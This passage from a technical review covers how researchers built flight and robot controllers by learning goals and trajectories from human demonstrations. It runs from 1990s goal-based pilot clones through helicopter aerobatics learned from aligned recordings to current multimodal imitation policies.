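The 1992 trees mapped a state directly to a control setting. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, uses level flight to explain what such rules leave out. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft has to climb, and uses the throttle or the elevator to make it climb. A 1992 tree may reproduce the pull on the stick, but it does not represent the climb that the pull was meant to produce.

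A goal-based clone has two parts:

*goal = g(state)*

*action = h(state, goal)*

Suppose the aircraft should be at 2,000 feet. The first rule, *g*, might set a target climb rate of 1 foot per second for every 10 feet the aircraft is too low, and the second, *h*, might raise the nose until the aircraft climbs at that rate. The target is then 5 feet per second at 1,950 feet and 30 at 1,700 feet. The clone can respond sensibly when it is 300 feet too low, even if the pilot was never that far below the correct height, provided both rules still hold that far from the recorded flights.

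Separating the two parts could also reduce the disagreement between pilots. The pilot who held altitude with the throttle and the two who used the elevator all wanted to return to the same height, so they could share *g* and differ only in *h*.

In 1986, W. J. Leech used decision trees to learn both goals and the control settings needed to reach them. The trees were for a plant that turned uranium hexafluoride gas into uranium dioxide pellets, a process that no expert fully understood. Leech first grew a tree that predicted the plant's yield from seven measurements, and found that only three of them mattered. Leech then grew a tree for each of the three, predicting it from the plant's 11 control settings. Operators could use the first tree to choose targets for the three measurements and the other trees to choose settings that would reach those targets. According to Sammut, the yield improved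 very significantly. A flight has no yield to predict, however, so researchers working on clones needed another source of goals.

### Asking an expert which control does what

Stirling's CHURPS (1995) took the goals from an expert. The name stands for Compressed Heuristic Universal Reaction Planners. The expert does not have to explain the skill, only to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity that matters. Stirling's example has five controls and three quantities:

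| Control | Effect on X | Effect on Y | Effect on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A planning program uses these ratings to assign controls to goals. For a large error it gives priority to the control with the strongest effect, and for a small one to a weaker control with few side effects. Suppose the operator wants to double Y while keeping X and Z steady. The program assigns C to Y, because C has the strongest effect on it. But C also disturbs Z a little, so the program uses B to correct Z, because A would disturb X.

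Skilled operators don't have time to plan like this while they work. Stirling therefore ran the planner in advance on every combination of zero, small and large errors, including cases where controls had failed, and used C4.5 to compress the resulting plans into decision trees. If X is off target, for example, the tree uses control A if it works, D if A has failed, and F if both have failed. An ordinary clone has no examples of such failures unless a pilot flew with a broken control. Once the tree has picked a control, a conventional controller moves it in proportion to the error.

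Stirling tested CHURPS on a simulated steel mill and on the Cessna simulator the 1992 team had used. The flight again had seven stages, but each stage needed much more detailed goals. The 1992 pilots had only been told where to start the long left turn and which headings would end it. For CHURPS, the same turn required a bank of 25° (within 2°), a pitch of 3° (within 5°), a speed of 100 knots (within 40) and a climb rate of 1 foot per second (within 5).

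Sammut reports that CHURPS produced smoother and more robust controllers than cloning, but gives no crash rates or results in turbulence. CHURPS also required much more from the expert than cloning did, because the expert supplied both the ratings and the targets. C4.5 learned from the planner's output, not from recorded flights. The result suggests that explicit goals help a controller, but it doesn't show whether a program can find those goals in a pilot's recordings.

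Shiraz and Sammut asked pilots for advice in smaller pieces. Their system, Parvaz, flew the aircraft until the pilot saw a mistake and paused the flight. It then listed how the current instrument readings differed from those in the case that had led to the rule it had just used. The pilot picked out the differences that mattered, and Parvaz added a new rule based on them. A pilot who could not explain the right action could take over and fly an example for a learning program to use.

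Three postgraduate students, one of them Shiraz, each built an autopilot that completed the 1992 flight plan. Their autopilots had 239, 209 and 97 rules, of which 131, 64 and 13 came from flown examples. The students made the rest by hand. One student tried to cover every state the aircraft might enter, while another wanted only to complete the plan and ended up with far fewer rules. A smaller set of rules is easier to read, but it may be smaller because it covers fewer states.

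### Learning goals and effects from recordings

Bain and Sammut wanted to build the same kind of controller with less help from an expert. Their system, GRAIL (Goal-directed Reactive Abduction from Inductive Learning), learns two sets of rules from recorded flights, one for the effects of the controls and one for the pilot's goals.

The effects rules come from reversing the usual question. C4.5 normally predicted the elevator setting from the state of the aircraft. Here it predicted how fast the nose would rise or fall from the elevator setting, where a negative setting means pulling back on the stick:

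| Elevator setting | Speed of the nose (positive is up) |
|---|---|
| −0.28 | 3 |
| −0.19 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1 |

The goals rules give the nose angle to aim for at each point of the take-off. Bain and Sammut print them as a short piece of code. If the angles are in tenths of a degree, as in the 1992 recordings, the code amounts to this:

| Position of the aircraft | Nose angle to aim for |
|---|---|
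| Before a fixed point on the take-off run | 0° |
| Past that point, but no higher than 68 feet | 2°, then 4° |
| From 68 to 1,919 feet | 10° |
| From 1,919 to 1,999 feet | 4° |
| Above 1,999 feet | 2° |

A trainee could learn from this table because it gives the angles the pilot was aiming for, whereas the 4° in the 1992 take-off tree was not such an angle. The rules also include the pilot's anticipation, because the nose starts to come down about 80 feet before the aircraft reaches 2,000 feet.

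GRAIL subtracts the present nose angle from the target angle to get the speed at which the nose should move. It then finds the effects rule with the closest speed and applies that rule's elevator setting. If the difference is 3 units, the setting is −0.28. If the difference is 60 units, the closest rule is still the one for 3, so GRAIL keeps the stick at −0.28 until the nose has almost reached the target angle.

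Bain and Sammut compared the size of the rules with those of the best 1992 clone:

| | Take-off, 1992 | Take-off, GRAIL | Landing, 1992 | Landing, GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 221 | 65 | 8,542 | 680 |
| Training examples | 1,804 | 1,014 | 8,428 | 3,072 |
| Recorded flights | 30 | 1 | 30 | 5 |

GRAIL learned from one flight instead of 30, but it needed a record every 0.2 seconds, not just at each control change, so its single take-off supplied more than half as many examples as the earlier 30. Using one flight also avoided inconsistencies between flights, which may account for some of the reduction in code size. Training the 1992 method on the same flight would have shown how much.

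The landing figures are not directly comparable, because the 1992 clone landed and GRAIL did not. Bain and Sammut describe GRAIL's approach to the runway as reasonable. They had some reason to expect GRAIL to cope better with different starting conditions, but wrote that this still had to be substantiated.

Bain and Sammut also had to choose which quantities GRAIL's effects rules should predict, and write the step that turns a target angle into a target speed. They had not finished the rules for airspeed, which responds to the throttle more slowly and depends on the angle of the nose. The goals were tied to one runway, so an aircraft that started its run further forward would still keep its nose level until it reached the same fixed point.

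### Correcting only what is off target

Camacho and Brazdil left the goals to people and concentrated on how a pilot corrects an error. Their incremental correction model turns the pilot's cycle of correcting, waiting and correcting again into a rule, which leaves the controls alone while everything is close to its target:

*Δcontrol = 0, if the situation is acceptable*

*Δcontrol = f(state, goals, other controls), otherwise*

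Here *Δcontrol* is the change in a control setting. One learned tree determines whether to act, and a second determines the size of the change.

The model includes two kinds of goal. In a level turn, the pilot has to hold the altitude, bank angle and climb rate throughout, and reach a final heading that ends the turn. Because the trees' inputs include how far the aircraft is from its target altitude, they can learn from turns flown at different heights. For example, being 50 feet too low is the same kind of example at 3,000 feet as at 8,000.

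This model produced the F-16 clones that flew all 90 level turns. The better clone stayed closer to its targets than the pilot did. A flight counted as a success if it didn't crash between the start and end of the turn. Half of the turns had also supplied the training data, and the other half had targets from the same range. One of the researchers was the only pilot, so the result doesn't show how well the model would copy anyone else. Camacho and Brazdil reported no flights in turbulence, which would have been a harder test of the clones' corrections.

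Even so, the clones tolerated frequent errors. On separate test data, the trees that decided whether to act were wrong in 37 to 42 per cent of cases. Lee's drone clone, by contrast, failed despite its near-perfect score on recorded flights. If Camacho and Brazdil's clone missed the moment when the pilot acted, the deviation was still there a moment later and the tree could respond then, whereas Lee's clone mostly repeated its last command.

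A third version of the F-16 clone shows that working from goals is not enough to make a clone robust. It used logical rules containing linear equations, which Camacho and Brazdil hoped would extend to deviations larger than any in the recordings. On test data it predicted the pilot's actions about as well as the CART version, but it could not fly all 90 turns. The equations extended too far and produced control movements so large that the aircraft became unstable. Camacho and Brazdil considered limiting the control values.

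The researchers also supplied much of this system themselves. They divided the flight plan into basic manoeuvres, set the target values for each one, wrote the code that switched from one to the next, and chose which instrument readings each tree could use.

### Learned goals in turbulence

Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, had a program learn both the goal settings and how to reach them in a realistic aircraft simulator. The clones flew their manoeuvres in turbulence. Isaac and Sammut then reused what the clones had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. This is more direct evidence of robustness than a count of lines of code, because the original flight path did not require those manoeuvres.

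The learned rules were model trees. A model tree tests the state, as a decision tree does, but has an equation at each end point instead of a label. A single equation can set how far to pull back in proportion to the missing height, which an ordinary tree has to approximate with several separate labels.

Isaac and Sammut got better results when they allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for what they called goal anticipation. For example, a pilot climbing to 2,000 feet might start to lower the nose at 1,920. This looks like a mistake if the program treats the pilot as still trying to climb, but it makes sense as an example of levelling off if the program is set to treat the pilot as having already switched to the next goal.

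### Following a generalised trajectory

In Isaac and Sammut's system, the rules for moving the controls still came from the pilot's actions. In 2004, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut used recordings of pilots mainly to learn which states the pilots were aiming for (*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*). Their system then calculated most of the control movements from a separate model of the aircraft.

The learned description of those states is called a generalised trajectory. Despite the name, it is not a line through the air, and the team did not average any flight paths to get it. It is a set of rules that gives a desired bank angle, pitch, airspeed and flap setting for wherever the aircraft happens to be. The clone chooses its action with the formula

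*Action = argmin_A diff(model(State, A), Trajectory)*

For each possible action *A*, the model predicts the state that would follow, and *diff* measures how far that state is from the desired one. *argmin* gives the action with the smallest difference.

The model of the aircraft was very simple. The team fitted three linear equations to three recorded flights, and the one for bank angle was

*r(t + 1) = 0.994 r(t) − 0.003 v(t) + 2.773 s(t) + 0.155*

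where *r* is the bank in degrees, *v* the airspeed, *s* the sideways position of the stick and *t* the time in seconds. Left banks are negative. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 100 knots with a left bank of 8°, and the trajectory calls for 9°. With the stick centred, the equation predicts a bank of −8.1° a second later. A stick position of about −0.33 brings the prediction to −9°, so the clone chooses that.

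On a flight the team had not used for fitting, the model's predicted bank angle was off by 0.43° on average. Šuc and colleagues had found in earlier work that errors in the model do little harm as long as it gets the direction of each effect right.

The team recorded three pilots flying a left-hand circuit in a simulated Pilatus PC-9, a two-seat training aircraft. The circuit included a take-off, four left turns and a landing. The scenery had few landmarks, so the team placed eight square windows in the sky, each 200 feet (61 metres) across, and asked the pilots to fly through them. The program received the direction from the aircraft to the next window as two angles, one horizontal and one vertical.

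From these recordings, a program called QUIN learned monotonic rules, which say that one quantity always rises or always falls as another rises. The rules for some of the flights were

*roll = M⁻(sideways angle to the window)*

*pitch = M⁻(vertical angle to the window)*

where *M⁻* means that the first quantity falls as the second rises. The simulator counted left banks and a raised nose as negative, but windows to the left and above as positive. In plain terms, the pilot banks further left the further left the window is, and raises the nose more the higher it is.

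These rules correct their own errors. If the aircraft turns too far left, the window is now to its right and the rule calls for a right bank. A gust that pushes the aircraft off course also changes the angle to the window, and the same rule brings it back, even if the pilot never demonstrated that recovery.

A more experienced pilot's recordings produced the same roll rule, but a pitch rule that also held the nose lower when the flaps were extended. So pilots with different levels of experience had very similar rules. Monotonic rules make such agreement easier because they record only the direction of a response, not how hard each pilot banked. The pilots also tended to leave the throttle alone, so the 1992 disagreement over throttle and elevator hardly arose.

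### How well the trajectory clones flew

The experienced pilot's rules gave only a direction, but flying an aircraft requires numbers. The team therefore generated 50 random pairs of functions that obeyed these rules and a few commonsense conditions, such as keeping the wings level when the window is straight ahead. They tested each pair in the simulator.

Of the 50 clones, 27 succeeded fully or partially. A clone succeeded fully if it flew through all eight windows and landed safely, and partially if it landed safely after flying through at least five windows and missing the others by less than 100 feet. Šuc and colleagues reported this success rate only for the experienced pilot's rules, so the three pilots' clones cannot be compared.

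A success rate of 54 per cent would be poor for a finished autopilot, but here the team had picked the numbers at random. It means that the direction of the response was enough for a safe flight about half the time. The team also tried a very simple pair of functions:

*roll = −1.8 × sideways angle*

*pitch = −1.0 × vertical angle + 0.02 × (flaps − 20)*

This clone flew the original circuit and a changed one, and coped with turbulence. It still did well when the team changed both −1.8 and −1.0 to −3 and slightly increased the flaps term.

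The team tested robustness mainly on ten clones that had fully completed the original circuit. All ten completed it fully or partially in turbulence, although they had learned from flights without any. Eight completed a changed route with a sharper left turn than any in the original plan and a climbing right turn. The recordings contained no climbing right turn. The results were similar when the team combined turbulence with the new route.

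This is the best evidence that working from goals made clones more robust, but all ten clones used one pilot's rules for roll and pitch, and Šuc and colleagues did not run the same tests on a 1992-style clone. Instead, they compared their results with earlier work on similar tasks, which used a different aircraft and route.

It is also hard to say how much of the success came from the pilots. An engineer who had never seen the recordings might well have written "bank towards the target in proportion to the angle". The researchers gave the clone the angle to the next window, whereas the 1992 clones had only coordinates and instrument readings. They also supplied the commonsense conditions and chose the four quantities that made up the trajectory. QUIN found the relations between these quantities, but the researchers' choice had made those relations simple.

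With this method, the clone still depended partly on the circuit it was trained on. The airspeed rule used the aircraft's position relative to the runway, so it might be wrong for another flight plan. The flap rule mapped airspeed directly to a control setting, as the 1992 trees had done.

Adding the goal to a clone's inputs does not give the same protection. Lee's drone clone still hardly used its goal after one or two rounds of DAgger. Substituting a different goal at that stage typically changed its command by no more than 0.02 metres per second. A trained network can ignore an input if it can predict the expert's actions without it. In the *argmin* formula, the desired state is part of the calculation that selects the action, so the clone has to use it.

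### Letting trial and error choose between conflicting actions

Pilots can reach the same goal in different ways, so a clone that learns their goals must still choose between conflicting actions. In *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning* (2004), Morales and Sammut kept the conflicting actions and used reinforcement learning to find which worked best.

They first described states by relations instead of exact numbers. In *Relational Representations and Traces for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Morales and Zaragoza explain the idea with the chess endgame of king and rook against a lone king. This endgame has more than 175,000 legal positions and nearly 4 million position-move pairs, but a player can choose a good move without knowing the exact squares. If the kings face each other with one square between them, and the rook is a safe distance away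 on the line that divides them, giving check is a good move. This rule covers more than 1,000 positions.

A flight program can group states in a similar way. For example, one group could be "the target is to the left and the wings are level", which covers many combinations of position and heading. The program lists the different actions that the human pilots took in each group. If one pilot banked gently and another banked hard, both actions stay on the list.

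The program then flies the aircraft itself and keeps a score, *Q(s, a)*, for each action *a* in each group of states *s*. After every action it updates the score:

*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

Here *r* is the reward that follows the action, *s′* is the next group of states, and *max Q(s′, a′)* is the score of the best action available there. The number *α* sets how far each new experience changes the score, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the score for a gentle bank is 4, the reward is 1 and the best score in the next group of states is 6. If *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9, the new score is 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 5.4 − 4), or 5.2. An action that repeatedly leads to trouble ends up with a low score.

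This avoids the problem with averaging. If some pilots pass a mast on the left and others on the right, both turns go on the list, and the program tries them and learns to choose one. It will not fly straight at the mast unless a pilot did, and then the crash would lower that action's score. The program doesn't need a record of which pilot took which action, because it scores each action by what happens next.

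Morales (2011) gave figures for the flight work in a later talk. The program took its first actions from five recorded flights. It then used them to explore and learn further actions, and after 20 trials it was finding almost nothing new. By then it had an average of 1.6 of the five possible aileron actions for each group of states, and 3.2 of the five possible elevator actions. The recordings had therefore narrowed the choice of aileron movements much more than that of elevator movements.

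A group can contain more than one action even when the pilots agreed. If it includes both nearby and distant targets, a hard bank may be right for one and a gentle bank for the other. Broad groups make learning faster, but they can make actions seem to conflict when the original numbers would show that the situations differed.

Morales and Sammut found that the combined method could fly an aircraft through different points in space and in different levels of turbulence. Morales also lists tests on flight plans other than the original. But the program had an easier task than the 1992 clones, since it did not have to take off or land, and the flaps and landing gear were already up. The throttle was also fixed, which removed one of the two methods that different pilots had used to hold altitude in 1992.

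People also have to define a reward and a set of useful relations for the method, and the program has to fly badly for a while to learn, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real aircraft. Morales also points out that a program limited to actions from its list may never find the best action, and may reach a state for which the list has none.

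## Can several flawed flights be combined into one good trajectory?

Several flawed flights can be combined into a trajectory better than any of them, provided the pilot was attempting the same path each time and the program first lines the flights up in time. Without that alignment, averaging the positions at each moment gives poor results even for a climb.

Suppose two pilots climb to 2,000 feet at 20 feet per second, and the second starts 20 seconds after the first.

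| Time (s) | First pilot (ft) | Second pilot (ft) | Average (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 120 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The average climbs at 10 feet per second for the first 20 seconds and again for the last 20, although neither pilot ever climbed at that rate. An aircraft could still fly it, but averaging can erase an aerobatic manoeuvre. If two pilots fly identical loops, but one is at the top whenever the other is at the bottom, their average height never changes.

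Even when two flights are lined up in time, their average may be physically impossible. Suppose drag grows with the square of speed, so that an aircraft needs 100 units of thrust to hold 10 metres per second and 400 to hold 20. Averaging a flight at each speed gives 15 metres per second with 250 units of thrust. But holding that speed takes only 225 units, so the aircraft would speed up.

The 1992 team did not face the timing problem because their trees tested the aircraft's state, not the elapsed time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* explains that flights need aligning when the learned trajectory depends on time.

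### One intended flight behind several recordings

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, worked out how to combine flights of a radio-controlled helicopter. An expert pilot, Garett Oku, flew each aerobatic manoeuvre several times. Experts make mistakes, but often different ones each time, so the flights together contain information about the flight he intended. The researchers treated each recording as a noisy copy of that intended flight, faster in some places and slower in others.

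For a single recording, their model comes down to three equations:

*z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + β_t + noise*

*y_j = z_{τ(j)} + δ_j + noise*

*c_t = ρ(z_t) + noise*

Here *z_t* is the state of the helicopter and its controls at moment *t* of the intended flight. In the first equation, the physics model *f* predicts the next state from the present one, and *β_t* corrects errors that *f* makes consistently at that point. In the second, *y_j* is the *j*-th record of the actual flight, *τ(j)* is the moment of the intended flight that it matches, and *δ_j* is the pilot's slow drift away from the right position. The third adds an expert's advice that some feature of the intended flight, *ρ(z_t)*, should be close to a given value *c_t*.

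From one record to the next, *τ(j)* moves forward by 1, 2 or 3 moments. The hidden flight has twice as many moments as the average recording, so a step of 2 is the average pace, 1 is half that pace and 3 is 1.5 times that pace. This allows for gradual changes of pace but not for a long wait. To combine the two climbs in the table, someone would first have to cut out the 20 seconds before the second pilot started.

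### Alternating between the timing and the trajectory

The program needs the intended trajectory to align the flights, and it needs the alignment to estimate the trajectory. It gets round this by starting with a rough guess and improving each in turn. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, give the procedure in six steps:

1. Spread each recording evenly along the hidden flight, and choose starting values for the noise.
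2. Estimate the hidden flight from the aligned recordings, the physics and the advice.
3. Re-estimate how large each kind of noise is.
4. Realign each recording with the new estimate of the hidden flight.
5. Re-estimate how often each recording moves forward by 1, 2 or 3 moments.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the results settle.

Step 2 uses a Kalman smoother, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements with a model of how a system moves. Suppose the helicopter's height is estimated at 50 metres, with a variance of 1, by applying the physics model to neighbouring moments. The aligned recordings average 53 metres, with a variance of 2. The physics estimate has half the variance, so it gets twice the weight, and the combined estimate is (2 × 50 + 53) / 3, or 51 metres.

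Step 4 uses dynamic time warping, which Sakoe and Chiba published in 1978 for speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. Let *Q(j, t)* be the best score for aligning the first *j* records if record *j* matches moment *t*. Then

*Q(j, t) = fit(j, t) + max[step(t − t′) + Q(j − 1, t′)]*

where *t′* can be *t − 1*, *t − 2* or *t − 3*. The *fit* term measures how closely the record resembles the hidden flight at that moment, and the *step* term how likely that change of pace is. With 100 records there are 3⁹⁹ possible sequences of steps, a number with 48 digits. The program needs at most about 60,000 comparisons, because it stores the best score for each pair of *j* and *t* and looks back at only three earlier ones.

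Step 4 treats the current estimate of the hidden flight as exact, so the procedure may not find the best overall answer. But Abbeel and colleagues report that it worked very well in practice.

### What the physics and the advice contribute

The physics model *f* keeps the trajectory close to something a helicopter can fly. The researchers fitted it to about 20 minutes of flight data and used the same crude model for every manoeuvre. It ignored the air the helicopter stirs up, and in some manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by as much as 3 g.

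Many of these errors recurred at the same point in each performance, but that became clear only once the flights were aligned. Alignment therefore improved the model of the helicopter as well as the trajectory. The researchers went on to fit a separate model for each moment *t*, giving a record from moment *t′* the weight

*W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)*

with *σ* usually between one and two seconds. If *σ* is one second, a record from a second away counts 37 per cent as much as one from the moment itself, and a record from two seconds away counts only 2 per cent.

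The advice deals with mistakes that the recordings have in common. If a pilot drifts east in every flip, more recordings only make the drift look more intentional. Coates and colleagues therefore specified that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips and rolls, and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. They allowed some noise in this advice, since no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot.

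*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, a workshop abstract by Coates, Abbeel and Ng on the same method, calls the result an "averaged" trajectory, in quotation marks. The quotation marks are justified because the alignment, the physics and the advice can all move the trajectory away from the mean of the recorded positions. But it is still much closer to an averaged trajectory than anything in the 1992 experiment, where the clones contained no path.

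### How well the helicopter flew

The pilot flew about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow, and the researchers usually kept the best five or so. The program worked out a target trajectory from these, and a separate controller flew it. Twenty times a second, the controller calculated the control movements that would keep the helicopter closest to the target over the next two seconds. It could therefore correct for a gust without a recording of the pilot doing so, something a behavioural clone generally cannot do.

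The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better under the controller than in his own demonstrations. Plots of the flights show that the controller usually followed the target more consistently than he did. The target was also better than his flights in places. Its loops were rounder and more alike than those he had flown, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

The same group's earlier controller had followed hand-designed trajectories. During rolls on the spot, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position was about 4.6 metres under that controller and 2.3 metres under the new one, which also used less thrust. The difference was greater for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The helicopter repeatedly failed this manoeuvre with a hand-designed trajectory but succeeded on its first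 attempt with the learned one.

The helicopter also flew a complete airshow of loops, rolls, flips and other manoeuvres in quick succession. On the first autonomous run, its typical distance from the target was 3.29 metres. The researchers then used data from the helicopter's own flights to improve the model of its physics, which cut the distance to 1.75 metres.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from combining several flights. The earlier controller had both a cruder model of the helicopter and a hand-designed target, so replacing either one could account for part of the improvement. A better test would have been to give the new controller the pilot's single best recording as its target, and then a plain average of the aligned flights.

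For one manoeuvre, the auto-rotation landing, Abbeel and colleagues did rely on a single recording. In an auto-rotation, the pilot lands with the engine off, using the air flowing up through the rotor to keep it turning. The difficult part is the flare, which slows the helicopter just above the ground. They took the pilot's best flare and slowed it down so that the helicopter would finish with no forward speed. The helicopter then made 25 landings without damage.

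### Learning from a single demonstration

Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, had a robot arm swing a pendulum from hanging down to standing upright. According to Coates and colleagues, the desired motion came from a single demonstration. Copying the person's movements was not enough, but the robot succeeded when it learned a model of the task and a reward function and used them to plan its own movements. Atkeson and Schaal found that planning with a model led to rapid learning. They also added a component that adjusted performance directly to make up for errors in the model.

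Schaal's companion study, *Learning From Demonstration*, compared different things a program can take from a demonstration. One test used a simulated pendulum whose motor could exert a torque of only 5 newton metres. Holding the pendulum out horizontally required 9.81 newton metres, so the program had to swing it back and forth to build up momentum, but too much would carry it past the top.

Schaal gave the program five successful demonstrations. When it used them to learn the demonstrator's policy, it could build up the swing straight away, but took as long to learn to balance the pendulum as a program that started from scratch. A second version used the demonstrations to learn a model of how the pendulum moves, and practised five times on this model after each trial. It needed only two or three trials to swing the pendulum up and keep it there.

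Schaal also tested pole balancing on a real robot arm. Without a demonstration, the arm took 10 to 20 trials to balance the pole reliably for more than a minute. After watching a person do it for 30 seconds, it succeeded in one trial. Demonstrations from various people in the laboratory worked, probably because the program was learning how the pole moves, which doesn't depend on who is holding it. Schaal considered a model of the pole's motion the most reliable thing to learn from a demonstration, because people balance poles partly by using information that an observer can't see.

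A program with a model of the pole still needs a goal. In these experiments Schaal supplied the goal as a reward, which is easy to write when the task is to keep a pole upright. A reward for a good tic-toc is much harder to write, so the helicopter group needed the pilot to show what the manoeuvre should look like.

### When there is no single intended flight

The helicopter method and the pendulum experiment both assume one intended trajectory. That is reasonable for one expert repeating one manoeuvre, but much less so for people with different strategies, such as the crane operators, some of whom swung the load hard to save time while others kept the swing small.

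Suppose one operator lets the load swing to 20° and another never lets it pass 2°. Time alignment can match the start and end of their movements, but the movements will still differ. If a program models both recordings as one intended trajectory plus noise, it may estimate an intended swing of about 11° and treat the 9° difference from each recording as error. This compromise might be physically possible, but neither operator intended it, and no one has tested its timing.

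The obvious remedy is to group the recordings first and find a separate trajectory for each group. Cuellar, Fourie and Shah (2025) do this in *An Alignment-Based Approach to Learning Motions from Demonstrations* with CALM, a system designed to learn robot movements from about two to five demonstrations. It repeatedly estimates which group each recording belongs to and updates each group's average trajectory, using dynamic time warping to compare trajectories. The user can set the number of groups or let the program infer it.

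While the robot moves, CALM compares its path so far with each of these average trajectories and follows the closest match. If someone pushes the robot from one route onto another, it can carry on along the new one. CALM also tracks how far through the movement the robot is, so a robot held still for a few seconds can continue from where it stopped. A controller on a fixed timetable would command a jump to where the robot should have been by then. Grouping works when people use a few distinct methods and stick to them. With so few demonstrations, though, there is little evidence to show whether an unusual one is a second method or just a bad attempt.

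Researchers still use time alignment in 2026, and they still make much the same assumption. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) uses it to prepare demonstrations that are assumed to follow the same general path at different speeds. *TSD* (2026) aligns every recording with a reference timeline and avoids constructing an artificial average trajectory.

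Alignment can also ignore useful differences in timing, because pace is sometimes part of the skill. *SURE* (2026) gives the example of one person who reaches for an object slowly and then closes the gripper fast, while another moves at an even pace. A frame-by-frame comparison would count this difference as an error, so the training method uses a softened form of time warping that tolerates it. *AdaTempo* (2026) instead aligns demonstrations to compare how fast people went at each stage of the task, then uses the pattern they share to decide how much the robot should speed up at each point.

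A single trajectory also fails when the right path depends on circumstances. A landing that worked in calm air may be wrong in a crosswind. *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* presents a method that learns adjustable versions of a manoeuvre from several demonstrations and can then generate a large class of trajectories. One might, for example, adjust the size of a loop.

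Abbeel and colleagues suggest building a library of short manoeuvres and having a planning program combine them in sequence, so that a pilot would not have to demonstrate every mission. This resembles the 1992 division of a flight into stages, except that a planner would replace the hand-written code that switched between them. The planner would still have to detect when no stored manoeuvre suited the situation.

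### Choosing the best flights instead

It may be simpler to discard the worst flights than to combine all of them. The helicopter group did some of this by keeping only about half of the demonstrations. Freitas and colleagues, who trained neural networks on aerobatics by 25 amateurs, relied on it more heavily. They needed a score for ranking the recordings, and calculated it as

*score = Σ mᵢ errᵢ^eᵢ*

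where *errᵢ* is one kind of error, *mᵢ* is its weight and *eᵢ* can make large errors count for more. Lower scores are better. An Immelmann, for example, should reverse the aircraft's heading. A volunteer who turned through 172° instead of 180° had an error of 8°, which the formula doubled to 16 points. Other terms measured how far the loop departed from a circle, how much the heading wandered and whether the aircraft rolled too far.

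Every flight that passes such a filter was completed by a volunteer in the simulator, so the researchers don't have to align it with anything or check that the simulated aircraft can fly it. But a filter accepts or rejects whole recordings. If one volunteer flies a perfect half loop and then spoils the roll, and another spoils the half loop but flies the roll perfectly, the filter may reject both recordings, whereas the helicopter method could have used the good part of each.

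The result also depends on what the score measures. A Half Cuban Eight should end at the height where it began, but Freitas and colleagues did not require this of amateurs, and their score did not include final height. They used the same score to choose the training flights and to grade the networks, so a network that finished at the wrong height would have lost no points for it. They also warn that five test flights per network are too few for firm conclusions.

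Filtering flights by score can unintentionally favour one strategy over another. If people who enter a manoeuvre fast tend to fly rounder loops, a strict filter will keep mostly fast entries. That may be why the network trained on the best 60 per cent of the Half Cuban Eights started the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots.

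## How do current methods learn from people who act differently?

Most current methods keep conflicting demonstrations in the training data and use a policy that can produce different actions for the same state. Such policies work well, but researchers disagree about whether this ability is the reason. The policies still perform better when trained on data from one skilled demonstrator than from several people of mixed skill.

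Most of this research uses robot arms. A person operates the arm remotely, and camera images often replace the measured state. Researchers call the data multimodal if several distinct, reasonable actions follow the same state.

### Mixtures and hidden styles

The simplest way to represent several actions is a mixture of distributions. Instead of a single number, the network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each:

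*π(a | s) = Σₖ wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²)*

Here *μₖ* is the centre of curve *k*, *σₖ* its spread, and *wₖ* the chance of using it. If half the pilots pass a mast by turning 20° left and half by turning 20° right, the network can centre one curve on each turn and give each curve a weight of 0.5. The policy picks a curve at random and draws an action from it. If the curves are narrow, the policy will almost never fly straight at the mast. The experimenter has to choose the number of curves in advance.

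Another approach adds a hidden variable *z* for whatever the log doesn't record, such as the demonstrator's style. The policy becomes *a = f(s, z)*. During training, a second network, the encoder, compresses the person's next actions into *z*, and the policy learns to reconstruct those actions from *s* and *z*. When the robot is working, it has no recorded actions to encode, so *z* is usually drawn at random. Training therefore includes a penalty, with weight *β*, that pushes the encoder's values of *z* towards the distribution used for that draw.

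If the penalty weight *β* is too large, *z* no longer separates the strategies. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues proved in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that, under their assumptions, the information *z* carries about the action is at most a constant divided by *β*. Distinguishing two equally common strategies takes one bit, so *z* cannot fully separate them once this limit falls below one bit. When they raised *β* in simulated navigation tasks, the information fell sharply and the success rate dropped towards zero.

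ACT is the best-known policy with a hidden variable. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for a pair of cheap robot arms. After training on 50 demonstrations of each task, ACT slotted a battery into a remote control in 96 per cent of attempts and opened a small condiment cup in 84 per cent. But it sets the hidden variable, *z*, to zero when it controls the robot, so it gives only one sequence of actions for each state.

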